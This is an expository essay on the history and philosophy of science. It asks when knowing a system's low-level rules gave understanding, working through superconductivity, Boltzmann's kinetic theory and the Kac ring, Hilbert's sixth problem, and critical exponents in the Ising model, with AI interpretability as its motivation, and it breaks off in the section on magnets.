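# When complete knowledge of low-level rules did and did not yield understanding: cases from past sciences and their lessons for AI interpretability

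## What it means to know the rules and still not understand

Scientists can describe exactly how the parts of many systems behave. The molecules of a gas obey the laws of mechanics, and the transistors of a computer chip switch on and off by fixed rules. A system's microdynamics are the rules by which its smallest parts, at some chosen level, change and affect one another. In several sciences, researchers could not explain what the whole system did even with the microdynamics in hand, sometimes for decades, and in some they still cannot. This problem matters in practice for interpretability, the research that tries to explain an artificial neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, because interpretability researchers can read every number in the network.

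Superconductivity is a simple case of knowing the rules without understanding. Below a certain temperature some metals lose all electrical resistance, an effect Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911. Physicists had the laws that govern electrons in a metal from 1926, once Heisenberg and Schrödinger had formulated quantum mechanics, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did not explain the effect until 1957. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson put the gap between having every necessary law and having the explanation at 30 years. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (2010) counts Bohr, Landau, Heisenberg and Feynman among those who tried without success, so a lack of talent does not explain the delay. When Bohr and Landau made their proposals, they had the laws but lacked a basic fact about the material as a whole, that a superconductor expels magnetic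 fields. Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld showed this only afterwards, in the 1930s.

### Laws, parameters and state

The classic picture of complete knowledge comes from *Essay on probabilities*, in which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and can carry out the necessary analysis. Nothing past or future would be uncertain to this mind, which later writers named Laplace's demon. Laplace thought a single molecule in air moves as regularly as a planet in its orbit, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance. He believed people would never reach such knowledge, though astronomy gave a faint idea of it. The passage is about prediction, and Laplace did not address whether the demon would also understand a gas or a superconductor.

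Complete knowledge in this sense has three components. Laws are the general rules, such as the equation for the motion of an electron. Parameters are the fixed quantities and wiring of one system, such as masses, charges and the strength of each connection between two neurons. The state is the condition of that system at one moment. Scientists can know some of these without the others, and how much they knew of each varied widely across ten well-studied cases.

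| System | Laws | Parameters | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases | Known (mechanics) | Partly known at first | Unknown, molecule by molecule |
| Magnets | Known in simplified models | Chosen by the modeller | Known only statistically |
| Chemical bonds | Known (quantum mechanics) | Known | Computable only approximately |
| Weather | Known (fluid mechanics, heat) | Mostly known | Measured with gaps |
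| Protein folding | Known | Sequence known, forces approximate | Starting shape unknown |
| *C. elegans*, a small roundworm | Partly known | Wiring known, most strengths missing | Partly recorded |
| Fruit fly | Partly known | Wiring known, most strengths missing | Mostly unknown |
| Microprocessor | Known | Known | Known |
| Cellular automata (grids of cells updated by a fixed rule) | Known | Known | Known |
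| Trained neural networks | Known | Known | Known |

The two animal cases call for caution because a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, leaves out most of the connection strengths. When a model built on a connectome fails to behave like the animal, the missing parameters may be the cause, so the failure does not by itself show that full knowledge is insufficient. Evidence on that point has to come from chips, cellular automata and neural networks, where nothing is missing, and from those cases in physics where the missing information turned out not to matter.

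### Four tests of understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the middle of the twentieth century, considered understanding a psychological by-product of science and of no interest to philosophy. For Hempel, explaining an event meant deducing it from laws and particular circumstances. By that standard, Laplace's demon explains everything. Woodward's *Explanation* gives a well-known counterexample. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the angle and the same laws, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. So a correct derivation from true laws can fail to explain.

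A more demanding standard looks at what a person who understands a system is able to do:

- Foresight: foresee the system's behaviour without running the full calculation.
- Intervention: answer correctly about changes that nobody has yet tried.
- Irrelevance: say which details do not matter, and why.
- Design: build such a system, or repair it.

The foresight test comes from de Regt and Dieks's *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), which counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container must raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Such pictures help many scientists, but the account does not require them,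 as *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) points out. Intelligibility depends on the skills of the people who use a theory, as *Technological Understanding* (2025) emphasises, and is not an intrinsic property of the theory. Two scientific communities may therefore judge the same theory differently.

Foresight alone is too easy to achieve. De Regt's 2017 book also requires the explanation to fit the evidence and be consistent. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that just-so stories, invented to fit the case in hand, still appear to qualify.

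Woodward's work supplies a check on such stories. For Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, an explanation has to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Their example is a plant whose height $Y$ depends on the water $X_1$ and the fertiliser $X_2$ that it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

Here $U$ stands for unknown influences. If a gardener changes the water by $\Delta X_1$ and the fertiliser by $\Delta X_2$, and the height changes by roughly $a_1\Delta X_1 + a_2\Delta X_2$, then the formula explains something about the height, although it falls far short of a law of nature. An intervention, as Hitchcock and Woodward define it, may affect the height only through the water or the fertiliser, so a high-pressure hose that damages the plant does not count. The formula also has a limited range, and fails if the gardener pours on a lot of water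 on the last day of the growing season. A theory of plant physiology would presumably survive many more such changes, which is why they regard it as the deeper explanation.

People can often answer what-if questions about a system whose output they cannot compute in their heads. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of a linear model that weighs the presence of thousands of words in a text. Nobody can add up all that evidence at a glance, but the weight on one word shows how the output would change if that word were absent.

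A complete simulation also does well on the intervention test, because its user can change a condition and run it again. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) found a corresponding gap in the early versions of Woodward's theory. Those versions can show that high-level explanations are legitimate, but they give no reason to think that such explanations are ever better than fine-grained physical ones.

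Woodward's gas example shows how the irrelevance test fills this gap. A mole of gas, some $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, expands at constant temperature into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. Even if someone could trace every molecule, which is impossible, the record would omit that almost every other arrangement of molecules with the same initial pressure, volume and temperature would have ended at the same final pressure. It would also omit which changes in the starting conditions would have led to a different one. Woodward considers both facts part of explaining the final pressure.

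The design test draws on *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), which extends the what-if idea to artefacts, so that an engineer shows understanding by inferring what a change to the design would do. A working device alone is limited evidence of understanding, since people can build machines by trial and error that they cannot explain. A successful change therefore counts in this report only if the designer could say beforehand why it would work.

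### Marr's three levels

The tests don't specify what kind of knowledge someone would need to pass them. In *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave an influential answer for systems that process information. He argued that we can't understand perception by studying only neurons, just as we can't understand flight by studying only feathers, because we need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers.

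Marr illustrates the idea with a supermarket cash register. The top level is the task, which is to add up prices, and the reason the machine adds rather than, for example, multiplies. That reason lies in what shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer pays for them in two separate piles. A customer who returns an item for a refund should have spent nothing on it. Together, these conditions define addition. The next level is the procedure, meaning a way of writing numbers and a method for combining them, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The lowest level is the physical parts. A mechanical register, an electronic one and a child with a pencil can all follow the same procedure.

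Because the levels constrain one another only loosely, someone can know one completely without understanding the others. An engineer with a cash register's full wiring diagram and every voltage in it could work out each number on the display without noticing that the machine adds. The wiring also doesn't show why it adds, because the reason has to do with shops and customers. Researchers who look only inside a device may therefore not find everything they need to understand it.

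Marr's scheme requires a system with a task, so it suits nervous systems, chips and trained networks better than gases or magnets. But Marr also used a bottle of gas to make a broader point. Physicists describe the gas at the level of temperature and pressure, without writing an equation for each particle, and then show that this description is consistent in principle with the particles.

### Is the lower level enough?

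Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, which he called the reductionist hypothesis. People tend to assume along with it that one could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. *More Is Different* argued against this second, "constructionist" hypothesis.

The argument begins with ammonia, a molecule in which one nitrogen atom sits on top of three hydrogens like the tip of a pyramid. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same for either side of the hydrogens, and a state that stays constant in time must share this symmetry. Such a state must therefore be an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse. A molecule that starts out as one pyramid turns inside out at a frequency of about $3 \times 10^{10}$ per second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that frequency. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a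 measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts. The same laws apply in every case, but the symmetrical mixture is useless for describing sugar, so chemists have to work with a molecule of fixed handedness. Physicists call this broken symmetry. Superconductivity is another instance, but its symmetry is much harder to visualise, which partly accounts for the 30 years physicists took to explain it.

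Laughlin and Pines took this argument further in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). The equation of ordinary quantum mechanics contains only a handful of known constants and describes almost everything on the human scale. Paul Dirac was referring to it in 1929 when he said that physicists now had the laws for all of chemistry. Yet nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. If a computer needs $N$ units of memory to represent one particle, it needs $N^k$ for $k$ particles. With $N = 1{,}000$, ten particles take $10^{30}$ units. Physicists can treat much larger systems with approximations, but Laughlin and Pines regard these as "art keyed to experiment", and least reliable where no experiment has yet shown what to look for.

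Laughlin and Pines make the more radical claim that some large-scale facts do not follow from the equation at all. For example, simple electrical measurements on superconducting rings give a particular combination of natural constants to high accuracy. They argue that approximate calculations cannot predict an exact result, and that this one would stay exact even if the underlying equation were different, because a general principle about ordered matter guarantees it. In their view, a physicist who had the equation but no experiments could not work out such principles.

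Reductionists reply that the higher-level laws still follow from the lower ones, even if nobody can carry out the derivation. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reports Steven Weinberg's claim that all arrows of explanation point down. Superconductivity supports this reply, since the theory of 1957 starts from electrons and the vibrating lattice of atoms and leaves quantum mechanics unchanged. *Less is Different* (2011) argues that the two views need not conflict, because in many examples large-scale behaviour is both novel and derivable from the lower-level theory. That also seems the better reading of the superconducting rings, since showing that the result holds for a whole class of underlying equations still shows something about those equations. The reply doesn't refute Anderson's narrower claim, which concerns what people can construct before they have the right concept. The 1957 derivation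 came after three decades of searching for such a concept.

One can also argue that a sufficiently accurate simulation leaves nothing to understand. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) describes this outlook as treating every phenomenon as a large collection of billiard balls, so that understanding ocean waves only requires simulating each molecule of water. The view is stronger than its critics tend to admit. With an exact simulation, scientists can make predictions and rerun it to see what would happen under different conditions, and engineers can test designs. A defender can add that the foresight test measures a human weakness, since Laplace's demon would not need shortcuts. De Regt and Dieks partly concede this when they make intelligibility depend on the scientist.

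The article takes the other side. It cites the climate scientist Isaac Held on the tension between simulation, which copies as much of a phenomenon as possible, and understanding, which comes from idealised models that capture its essence. It also argues that even a perfect replica would produce only correlations. That claim is too strong, because anyone who can change one thing in the replica and run it again learns about causes. Woodward's gas example provides a better objection. Nearly all arrangements of the molecules lead to the same pressure. This is a fact about gases, whoever does the computing, and no single run shows it. The demon could discover it by running a vast number of arrangements, but only after deciding to sort the results by pressure, a quantity that does not appear in the laws of molecular collision.

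## Gases: from colliding molecules to heat and irreversibility

Heat flows from a hot body to a cold one, and never back by itself. The second law of thermodynamics expresses this with a quantity called entropy, which can grow in an isolated system but cannot shrink. Rudolf Clausius introduced the term in the 1860s and defined entropy in terms of heat and temperature, without mentioning molecules.

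Isaac Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli formulated the first quantitative theory of a gas as particles in motion, which scientists then largely forgot for a century, as Gottwald and Oliver (2009) recount in *Boltzmann's dilemma*. Yet nobody had derived the one-way behaviour of a gas from Newton's laws when the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann attempted it in 1872. The derivation is difficult because the laws work equally well in both directions of time. A film of two colliding molecules, played backwards, shows another collision that the laws allow, but milk that has mixed into coffee never unmixes.

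According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), Boltzmann claimed in his first paper on the second law, in 1866, to prove it from mechanics. Thirty years later he stated that mechanics alone could never prove it, because the law also depends on probability.

### Boltzmann's argument of 1872

A full description of a gas lists the position and velocity of every molecule. Boltzmann worked instead with the velocity distribution $f(v)$, which gives the share of molecules that have each velocity. James Clerk Maxwell had found its form for a gas in equilibrium:

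$$f(v) = A\,e^{-|v|^2/B}$$

Here $B$ is proportional to the absolute temperature and $A$ makes the shares add up to one. Maxwell argued that collisions leave this distribution unchanged. Boltzmann wanted to show that a gas with any other distribution moves towards it.

He treated the molecules as hard spheres, spread evenly through a container and moving in all directions equally. In a thin gas, $f$ changes only when two molecules collide, so he needed to know how often molecules with velocity $v_1$ hit molecules with velocity $v_2$. The true number depends on where each molecule is, which $f$ does not record. Boltzmann took it to be proportional to

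$$N^2 f(v_1)\,f(v_2)$$

where $N$ is the number of molecules. Multiplying the two shares amounts to assuming that molecules about to collide are uncorrelated, so that the velocity of one gives no clue to the velocity of the other. Physicists call this the molecular chaos assumption. Boltzmann thought it almost self-evident and offered no argument for it.

This assumption let him work out how $f$ changes. Collisions between molecules with velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$ remove molecules from those velocities, at a rate proportional to $f(v_1)f(v_2)$. Other collisions start from velocities $v_1'$ and $v_2'$ and end with $v_1$ and $v_2$, at a rate proportional to $f(v_1')f(v_2')$. The Boltzmann equation gives the rate at which $f$ changes as the difference between these two rates, summed over all possible collisions. It contains only $f$, so the current distribution is enough to calculate later ones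 without following individual molecules.

Boltzmann then defined a quantity, now called $H$, that is large when the molecules crowd into a few velocities and small when they spread over many:

$$H = \int f \ln f \; d^3v$$

To see why $H$ falls, write $a$ for $f(v_1)f(v_2)$ and $b$ for $f(v_1')f(v_2')$. Under the Boltzmann equation, each collision together with its opposite changes $H$ at a rate proportional to

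$$(b-a)(\ln a-\ln b)$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the first bracket is positive and the second negative, and if $a$ is larger, the signs swap. The product is never positive, so $H$ can never rise. It stops falling only when $a$ equals $b$ for every collision, and the distribution is then Maxwell's. This result is the H-theorem. For example, if half the molecules start out fast and the other half slow, collisions share out the energy until one temperature describes them all. With its sign reversed, $H$ serves as entropy and extends the concept to gases that have not yet reached equilibrium.

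Boltzmann wrote that he had rigorously proved that a gas approaches Maxwell's distribution whatever its initial distribution of energy. His contemporaries believed him. An 1888 recommendation for his membership of the Prussian Academy of Sciences named this proof as his main achievement.

### The objections of Loschmidt and Zermelo

By then Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's former teacher and lifelong friend, had found the difficulty. In 1876 he imagined a container in which one atom moves while all the others lie still at the bottom. Collisions spread the motion until, after some time $\tau$, the gas looks settled. If every velocity is then reversed, the atoms retrace their paths, and after another period $\tau$ a single atom again has all the energy. Reversing the velocities leaves $H$ unchanged, so if $H$ fell during the first period, it must rise during the second. Newton's laws therefore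 don't imply that $H$ always falls.

Boltzmann replied in 1877 that starting states of this kind are so improbable that physicists can ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as unsatisfactory, because any reasonable measure of probability gives a state and its reversal the same value. Physicists who ignore one must therefore ignore the other, which would mean ignoring every gas that is out of equilibrium.

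Samuel Burbury and George Bryan identified the source of the trouble in 1894. The molecular chaos assumption treats the two directions of time differently, because it applies to molecules before they collide and not afterwards. If Boltzmann had applied it to the velocities after a collision, similar algebra would have shown $H$ rising, and nothing in mechanics favours one choice over the other. Dekkers and Landsman explain in *Irreversibility and randomness* that two molecules that have just collided are correlated, since both velocities come from the same impact. If the motion is reversed, these molecules are about to collide and already correlated, so the assumption is false for them.

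Ernst Zermelo raised a different objection in 1896. Henri Poincaré had proved that a mechanical system with fixed energy in a closed container will, for almost every starting state, eventually return arbitrarily close to that state, so $H$ must eventually rise back too. Boltzmann accepted the theorem but asked how long the return would take. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a thousand ones in a row are possible, has never seen it happen, and concludes that the dice are loaded. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (Goldstein, 2001) puts the wait for a gas of $10^{20}$ particles at about $10^{10^{20}}$, a number so large that it makes no practical difference whether the unit is seconds or years.

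### Counting arrangements

Boltzmann's longer answer, also from 1877, does not involve collisions. He divided the possible positions and momenta of a single molecule into small cells and counted the molecules in each cell. Swapping two molecules in different cells produces a new arrangement but leaves these counts unchanged, so one set of counts usually corresponds to a great many arrangements. Boltzmann found that, for a given number of molecules and total energy, the set with the most arrangements is Maxwell's distribution. The logarithm of the number of arrangements is roughly $-NH$.

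This gave entropy a new meaning, as a measure of how many arrangements of the molecules fit a given macroscopic description. Equilibrium is the description that by far the most arrangements fit. Suppose we remove a partition that had confined a gas to the left half of a box. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so the number of possible arrangements of $N$ molecules grows by a factor of $2^N$. For $10^{20}$ molecules, arrangements with all of them on the left are a negligible fraction of the total.

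The argument has weaknesses. Boltzmann first tried cells of equal size in energy, which gave the wrong distribution. He got the right one only with cells of equal size in position and momentum, a choice that the counting itself does not justify. The calculation also assumes that the molecules exert no forces on each other, so it applies only to ideal gases. Most importantly, it leaves out motion, so it shows that equilibrium arrangements are common but not that a gas which starts elsewhere will reach one. Boltzmann seems to have been content with the argument for only a few years, and his *Lectures on Gas Theory* in the 1890s went back to collisions.

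### The Kac ring

In 1956 the mathematician Mark Kac proposed a model simple enough that anyone can check these arguments by hand. $N$ balls, each black or white, sit at equally spaced sites around a circle. Some of the edges between neighbouring sites carry a marker. At every step all the balls move one site clockwise, and a ball that crosses a marker changes colour. The rule is exact. It is also reversible, because if the balls move anticlockwise, they retrace their history.

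The macroscopic variable is the imbalance $\Delta$, the number of black balls minus the number of white ones. If $b$ black balls and $w$ white balls stand just in front of a marker, then after one step

$$\Delta(t+1) = \Delta(t) + 2w - 2b$$

This equation is exact but incomplete, since nobody can work out $w$ and $b$ from the imbalance alone. The counterpart of molecular chaos is to assume that black and white balls are equally likely to face a marker. If a share $\mu$ of the edges carry markers, the equation becomes

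$$\Delta(t+1) = (1-2\mu)\,\Delta(t)$$

With markers on a tenth of the edges, the imbalance is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. For a ring of 1,000 black balls with 100 markers, it should fall from 1,000 to 800, 640 and then 512, and be below 1 after 31 steps.

The true behaviour depends on where the markers are. The table compares the prediction with two orderly placements of the same 100 markers.

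| Step | Predicted imbalance | Marker on every tenth edge | 100 markers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 640 | 600 | 996 |
| 5 | 328 | 0 | 800 |
| 10 | 107 | −1,000 | 980 |
| 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three columns agree at the first step. They differ at the second because of where the newly white balls sit relative to the markers. If the markers stand in a row, 99 of these 100 balls pass another marker and turn black again, whereas none do if the markers are ten edges apart. The assumption requires that about ten do, as usually happens with randomly placed markers. *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?* (2016) gives an even more extreme exception, in which the whole ring switches between black and white at every step.

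Most placements are not orderly. Gottwald and Oliver calculated the average imbalance over all random placements and found that it follows the predicted curve exactly for the first $N$ steps. Their formula for how far individual rings typically stray from this average gives at most about 67 for 1,000 balls, or 7% of the ring, at any time in the first half-turn. For a million balls it gives about 2,100, or 0.2%, so in a big ring nearly every placement produces nearly the same curve.

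*Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* asks why a statistical assumption belongs in a mechanical model, and what "uncorrelated" could mean there. The ring suggests that the assumption is either true or false at each step for any one ring, but is useful because it is close to true for a limited time in the vast majority of rings.

The time limit comes from the exact rule. After $N$ steps, every ball is back at its own site and has crossed every marker once. With an even number of markers, as in the example, all the original colours return. With an odd number, every colour is reversed, and the original colours return after $2N$ steps. The predicted imbalance stays near zero, so the prediction fails completely for late times. The imbalance averaged over random marker placements even grows during the second $N$ steps, which Gottwald and Oliver call "anti-Boltzmann" behaviour. *A rigourous demonstration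 of the validity of Boltzmann's scenario* (2017) gives a bound under which a large ring very probably stays near an even balance, but only over periods that grow more slowly than $N$.

The ring also reproduces Loschmidt's objection. After 20 steps, a typical ring looks evenly mixed. If the balls then move anticlockwise, they are all black again 20 steps later, although the assumption predicts that the mixture stays even. The assumption fails because each ball's colour at the reversal depends on the markers it is about to cross, just as the velocities of reversed molecules depend on each other.

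Many physicists have tried to support Boltzmann with the ergodic hypothesis that a system eventually passes through every arrangement its energy allows. The ring settles without doing this. As *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points out, a ring passes through at most $2N$ of its $2^N$ colourings, which for 1,000 balls is at most 2,000 out of about $10^{301}$.

### Typicality and the special starting state

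Goldstein argues that a phenomenon is explained once someone has shown that it is typical, meaning that it occurs for all starting states except a set of negligible size. For a gas, size means volume in the space of all possible positions and momenta, a natural choice because the molecules' motion leaves this volume unchanged. He thinks physicists are sure that perpetual motion machines are impossible more because Boltzmann showed why they would fail than because every attempt has failed.

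Such an explanation does well on the irrelevance test, since it shows that the exact positions of the molecules hardly matter. Philosophers have still asked whether it explains anything, given that exceptions remain possible. Goldstein replies that all scientific reasoning involves uncertainty, and that Boltzmann's critics were asking for more certainty than any theory offers. He seems right on this point, since an engineer would have no reason to reject an account of steam that fails once in $10^{10^{20}}$ years.

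The complaint that the sizes of the regions alone do not make anything move is harder to answer. In a Kac ring with no markers, evenly mixed colourings still vastly outnumber the rest, but a black ring stays black for ever. An explanation therefore also needs to show that the motion carries most states from the small region into the large one. Goldstein argues that the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" to avoid doing so. This is plausible for a gas, but it is not a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Boltzmann never supplied one, and that nobody has derived a statistical version of the H-theorem from the ergodic hypothesis either.

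Typicality also does not single out a direction of time. When a gas is halfway through spreading across its box, almost every molecular arrangement consistent with that state leads to a more even gas later. Because the laws are reversible, the same reasoning implies that the gas was almost certainly more even earlier too. That is false, since the gas began in one half of the box. To get the past right, physicists have to add the assumption that the gas started in a state of low entropy.

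An experimenter prepares that state for a gas in a laboratory by using other sources of low entropy. Goldstein traces these sources back to the Sun, and from there to the early universe. The Earth receives the Sun's energy as a few energetic photons and radiates it away as many weak ones, which have much more entropy in total. Roger Penrose estimated that the possible starting states of the universe occupied one part in $10^{10^{123}}$ of the available volume.

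Boltzmann once suggested that this low entropy was a chance fluctuation in an older universe already in equilibrium. Richard Feynman called the idea ridiculous. A fluctuation just large enough to produce the present world would be far more likely than one that also produced a real and more orderly past, so nobody would have reason to expect the next fossil or history book to agree with the last. Feynman concluded that physicists must assume the orderly past as an extra hypothesis. Goldstein hopes for a less arbitrary explanation. Gravity pulls matter into clumps, so matter spread evenly through space has very low entropy, and an even spread is arguably the most natural way for a universe to begin.

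### Hilbert's sixth problem

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms, with Boltzmann's theory as the guide. This was part of the sixth problem on his list of open problems. The first stage of the derivation goes from Newton's laws to the Boltzmann equation, and the second goes from the Boltzmann equation to the equations of fluid motion.

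The first stage was much harder. Harold Grad worked out the conditions under which it could succeed. The number of molecules $N$ has to grow without limit and their diameter $\varepsilon$ has to shrink to zero, while the collision rate $\alpha = N\varepsilon^2$ stays fixed. In 1975 Oscar Lanford completed the proof for this limit, but only for about two fifths of the average time between a molecule's collisions. Over longer periods, molecules may meet again, directly or through chains of other molecules, and these repeated meetings could create the correlations that Boltzmann had assumed were absent.

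Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, removed this restriction. In earlier work they had treated a gas in open space, where the molecules eventually fly apart and stop colliding. They now proved the result for a box in which a molecule that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side, so the number of collisions has no upper limit. Boltzmann had to assume molecular chaos at every moment. Deng, Hani and Ma assumed only that the molecules start out independent of one another, apart from not overlapping, and showed that repeated collisions disturb this independence too little to matter in the limit.

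The result holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution, which for gases close to equilibrium is forever. However, the theorem describes what happens as the molecules become ever smaller and more numerous. For molecules of a given size, as in a real bottle of gas, the proof covers only times much shorter than $\sqrt{\log|\log\varepsilon|}$, which is only about 1.8 even when a molecule is a ten-billionth of the width of the box.

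Long times matter because the collision rate $\alpha$ also grows without limit in the second stage. The more frequent the collisions, the longer the Boltzmann equation has to remain valid, measured in average times between collisions. Frequent collisions bring each small region of the gas close to a Maxwell distribution determined entirely by the region's density, average velocity and temperature. Using earlier results for this stage, Deng and colleagues derived the Euler equations for a compressible fluid without friction. For gases near equilibrium, they also derived the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include friction and the flow of heat from warmer places to cooler ones.

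The proof shows what physicists had to add to Newton's laws. They needed a probability measure over starting arrangements, because without one "almost all" has no meaning. They needed a few macroscopic variables, first the velocity distribution at each place and then density, velocity and temperature. They needed a limit of infinitely many molecules, which makes the exceptions negligible. Finally, they had to assume that the molecules start out independent of one another. Dekkers and Landsman point out that the only justification anyone has given for this last assumption is that it works. They also note that the theorem concerns averages over many possible gases and does not identify which individual arrangements obey the Boltzmann equation.

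Yu Deng won a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work. Kenig's tribute, *On particles and waves* (2026), credits the three mathematicians with solving Hilbert's problem for a rarefied gas of hard spheres.

In a critical reply, *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025), the philosopher of science Shan Gao objects mainly that the proof is restricted to rarefied gases. In the limit that the proof uses, the molecules fill a vanishing share of the box. Gao argues that the resulting equations therefore describe an idealised thin gas, not a real liquid, in which the molecules are tightly packed and attract one another. Gao also objects that raising the collision rate undermines the independence on which the first stage relies. This objection is weaker, because the proof raises the rate only after taking the first limit, or slowly enough for the gas to remain thin, and Gao accepts that independence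 is plausible in a thin gas. The objection about scope is correct, and Gao lists dense gases, liquids and derivations that bypass the Boltzmann equation as open problems. Mathematicians have made some progress on such derivations, but Kenig notes that they have so far needed extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces on the particles. Engineers use the same fluid equations for water as for air, although nobody has yet rigorously derived them from the motion of water molecules.

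## Magnets and boiling fluids: why different substances share the same numbers

Water and air obey the same fluid equations although their molecules differ. Close to a special temperature, the agreement between substances extends even to magnets, whose atoms do not flow, and physicists can express it as a single shared number. They had written down the rules of a simple magnet in the 1920s but did not explain the agreement until the 1970s.

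### Critical points

In a sealed container of carbon dioxide, liquid and vapour can exist side by side with different densities. Thomas Andrews found in 1869 that the two densities approach each other as the temperature rises. At 31.1°C and 73 atmospheres the difference disappears, and above that temperature the container holds only one kind of fluid. Physicists call this the critical point. Magnets also have a critical point. Iron loses its magnetisation as it heats up and has none above a critical temperature $T_c$.

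Just below $T_c$, the difference in density follows a power law:

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{gas}} \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}$$

The magnetisation of a magnet follows the same law. The power $\beta$, called a critical exponent, describes how abruptly the difference vanishes. The difference halves when the temperature comes four times closer to $T_c$ if $\beta$ is 1/2, and eight times closer if $\beta$ is 1/3.

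Johannes van der Waals proposed the first theory of this behaviour in 1873. He corrected the law for a dilute gas by giving molecules a size and an average attraction to their neighbours. Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss later treated magnets similarly, with each atom responding to the average direction of the atoms around it. These mean-field theories all give $\beta = 1/2$, but Andrews's measurements fit a value much closer to 1/3. In *Theories of Matter*, Kadanoff (2010) suggests that few scientists pursued the discrepancy because no theory gave any other value.

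In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared eight fluids. When he divided each temperature and density by its value at the critical point, the measurements all fell on one curve. *Law of corresponding states*, a physics lecture note, gives its formula:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{gas}}}{\rho_c} \approx \frac{7}{2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_c}\right)^{1/3}$$

At 1% below the critical temperature, this makes the difference about 75% of the critical density $\rho_c$. Van der Waals's equation gives only 40%. Magnets have similar exponents. In the 1960s Peter Heller and George Benedek measured an exponent of about 0.33 for manganese fluoride, a magnetic crystal.

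### The Ising model

Ernst Ising studied the simplest model of a magnet with his adviser, Wilhelm Lenz. Each site of a regular grid holds a spin $\sigma$, which is either $+1$ (up) or $-1$ (down). Neighbouring spins tend to align with a strength $K$, and an outside magnetic field $h$ favours one direction. The probability of any complete arrangement of spins is

$$P \propto \exp\Big(K\sum_{\text{neighbours}} \sigma_i\sigma_j + h\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)$$

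That is the entire rule. $K$ is the energy of the interaction divided by the temperature, so it grows as the magnet cools. With $K = 1$ and no field, two isolated spins are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to point the same way as opposite ways.

The same model can stand for a fluid if $+1$ means that a site contains a molecule and $-1$ means that it is empty. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* calls this a crude approximation of a real fluid, yet its critical exponents come close to the measured ones. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, reproduces a comparison of $\beta$ from 1971:

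| System | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, measured | 0.35 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model, computed | 0.315 |
| Two-dimensional Ising model, exact | 0.125 |

Later calculations moved the three-dimensional Ising value to about 0.326. Physicists call the sharing of exponents by different substances universality. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) cites measured values of 0.34 to 0.36 in several fluids and 0.385 in heptane as reason to doubt that fluids behave like the Ising model. However, the power law is exact only in the limit as the temperature approaches $T_c$, and fluids have correction terms that magnets lack. A fit to measurements taken too far from $T_c$ can therefore give a different exponent. This makes the high values weaker evidence than they appear, though it may not explain all of them.

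### What Onsager's solution left out

Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in 1944, and C. N. Yang then calculated its magnetisation and found $\beta = 1/8$. Mean-field theory was therefore wrong for a system whose rules were completely known.

Onsager's solution did not explain why different substances share an exponent. He had solved one model on a flat grid, and his method did not extend to three dimensions. The calculation also did not show which features of the model the exponent depended on. Even solving every fluid and magnet exactly would only have produced a list of matching answers. Batterman makes the same point with rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the drops in one shower may explain its rainbow, but a collection of such explanations does not explain why showers with different drops produce the same pattern.

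Researchers at King's College London, led by Cyril Domb, calculated approximate exponents for three-dimensional Ising models by expanding quantities such as the magnetisation in powers of $K$ or $e^{-K}$. The exponents were roughly the same for grids with different geometries, and they roughly matched those measured in fluids and magnets.

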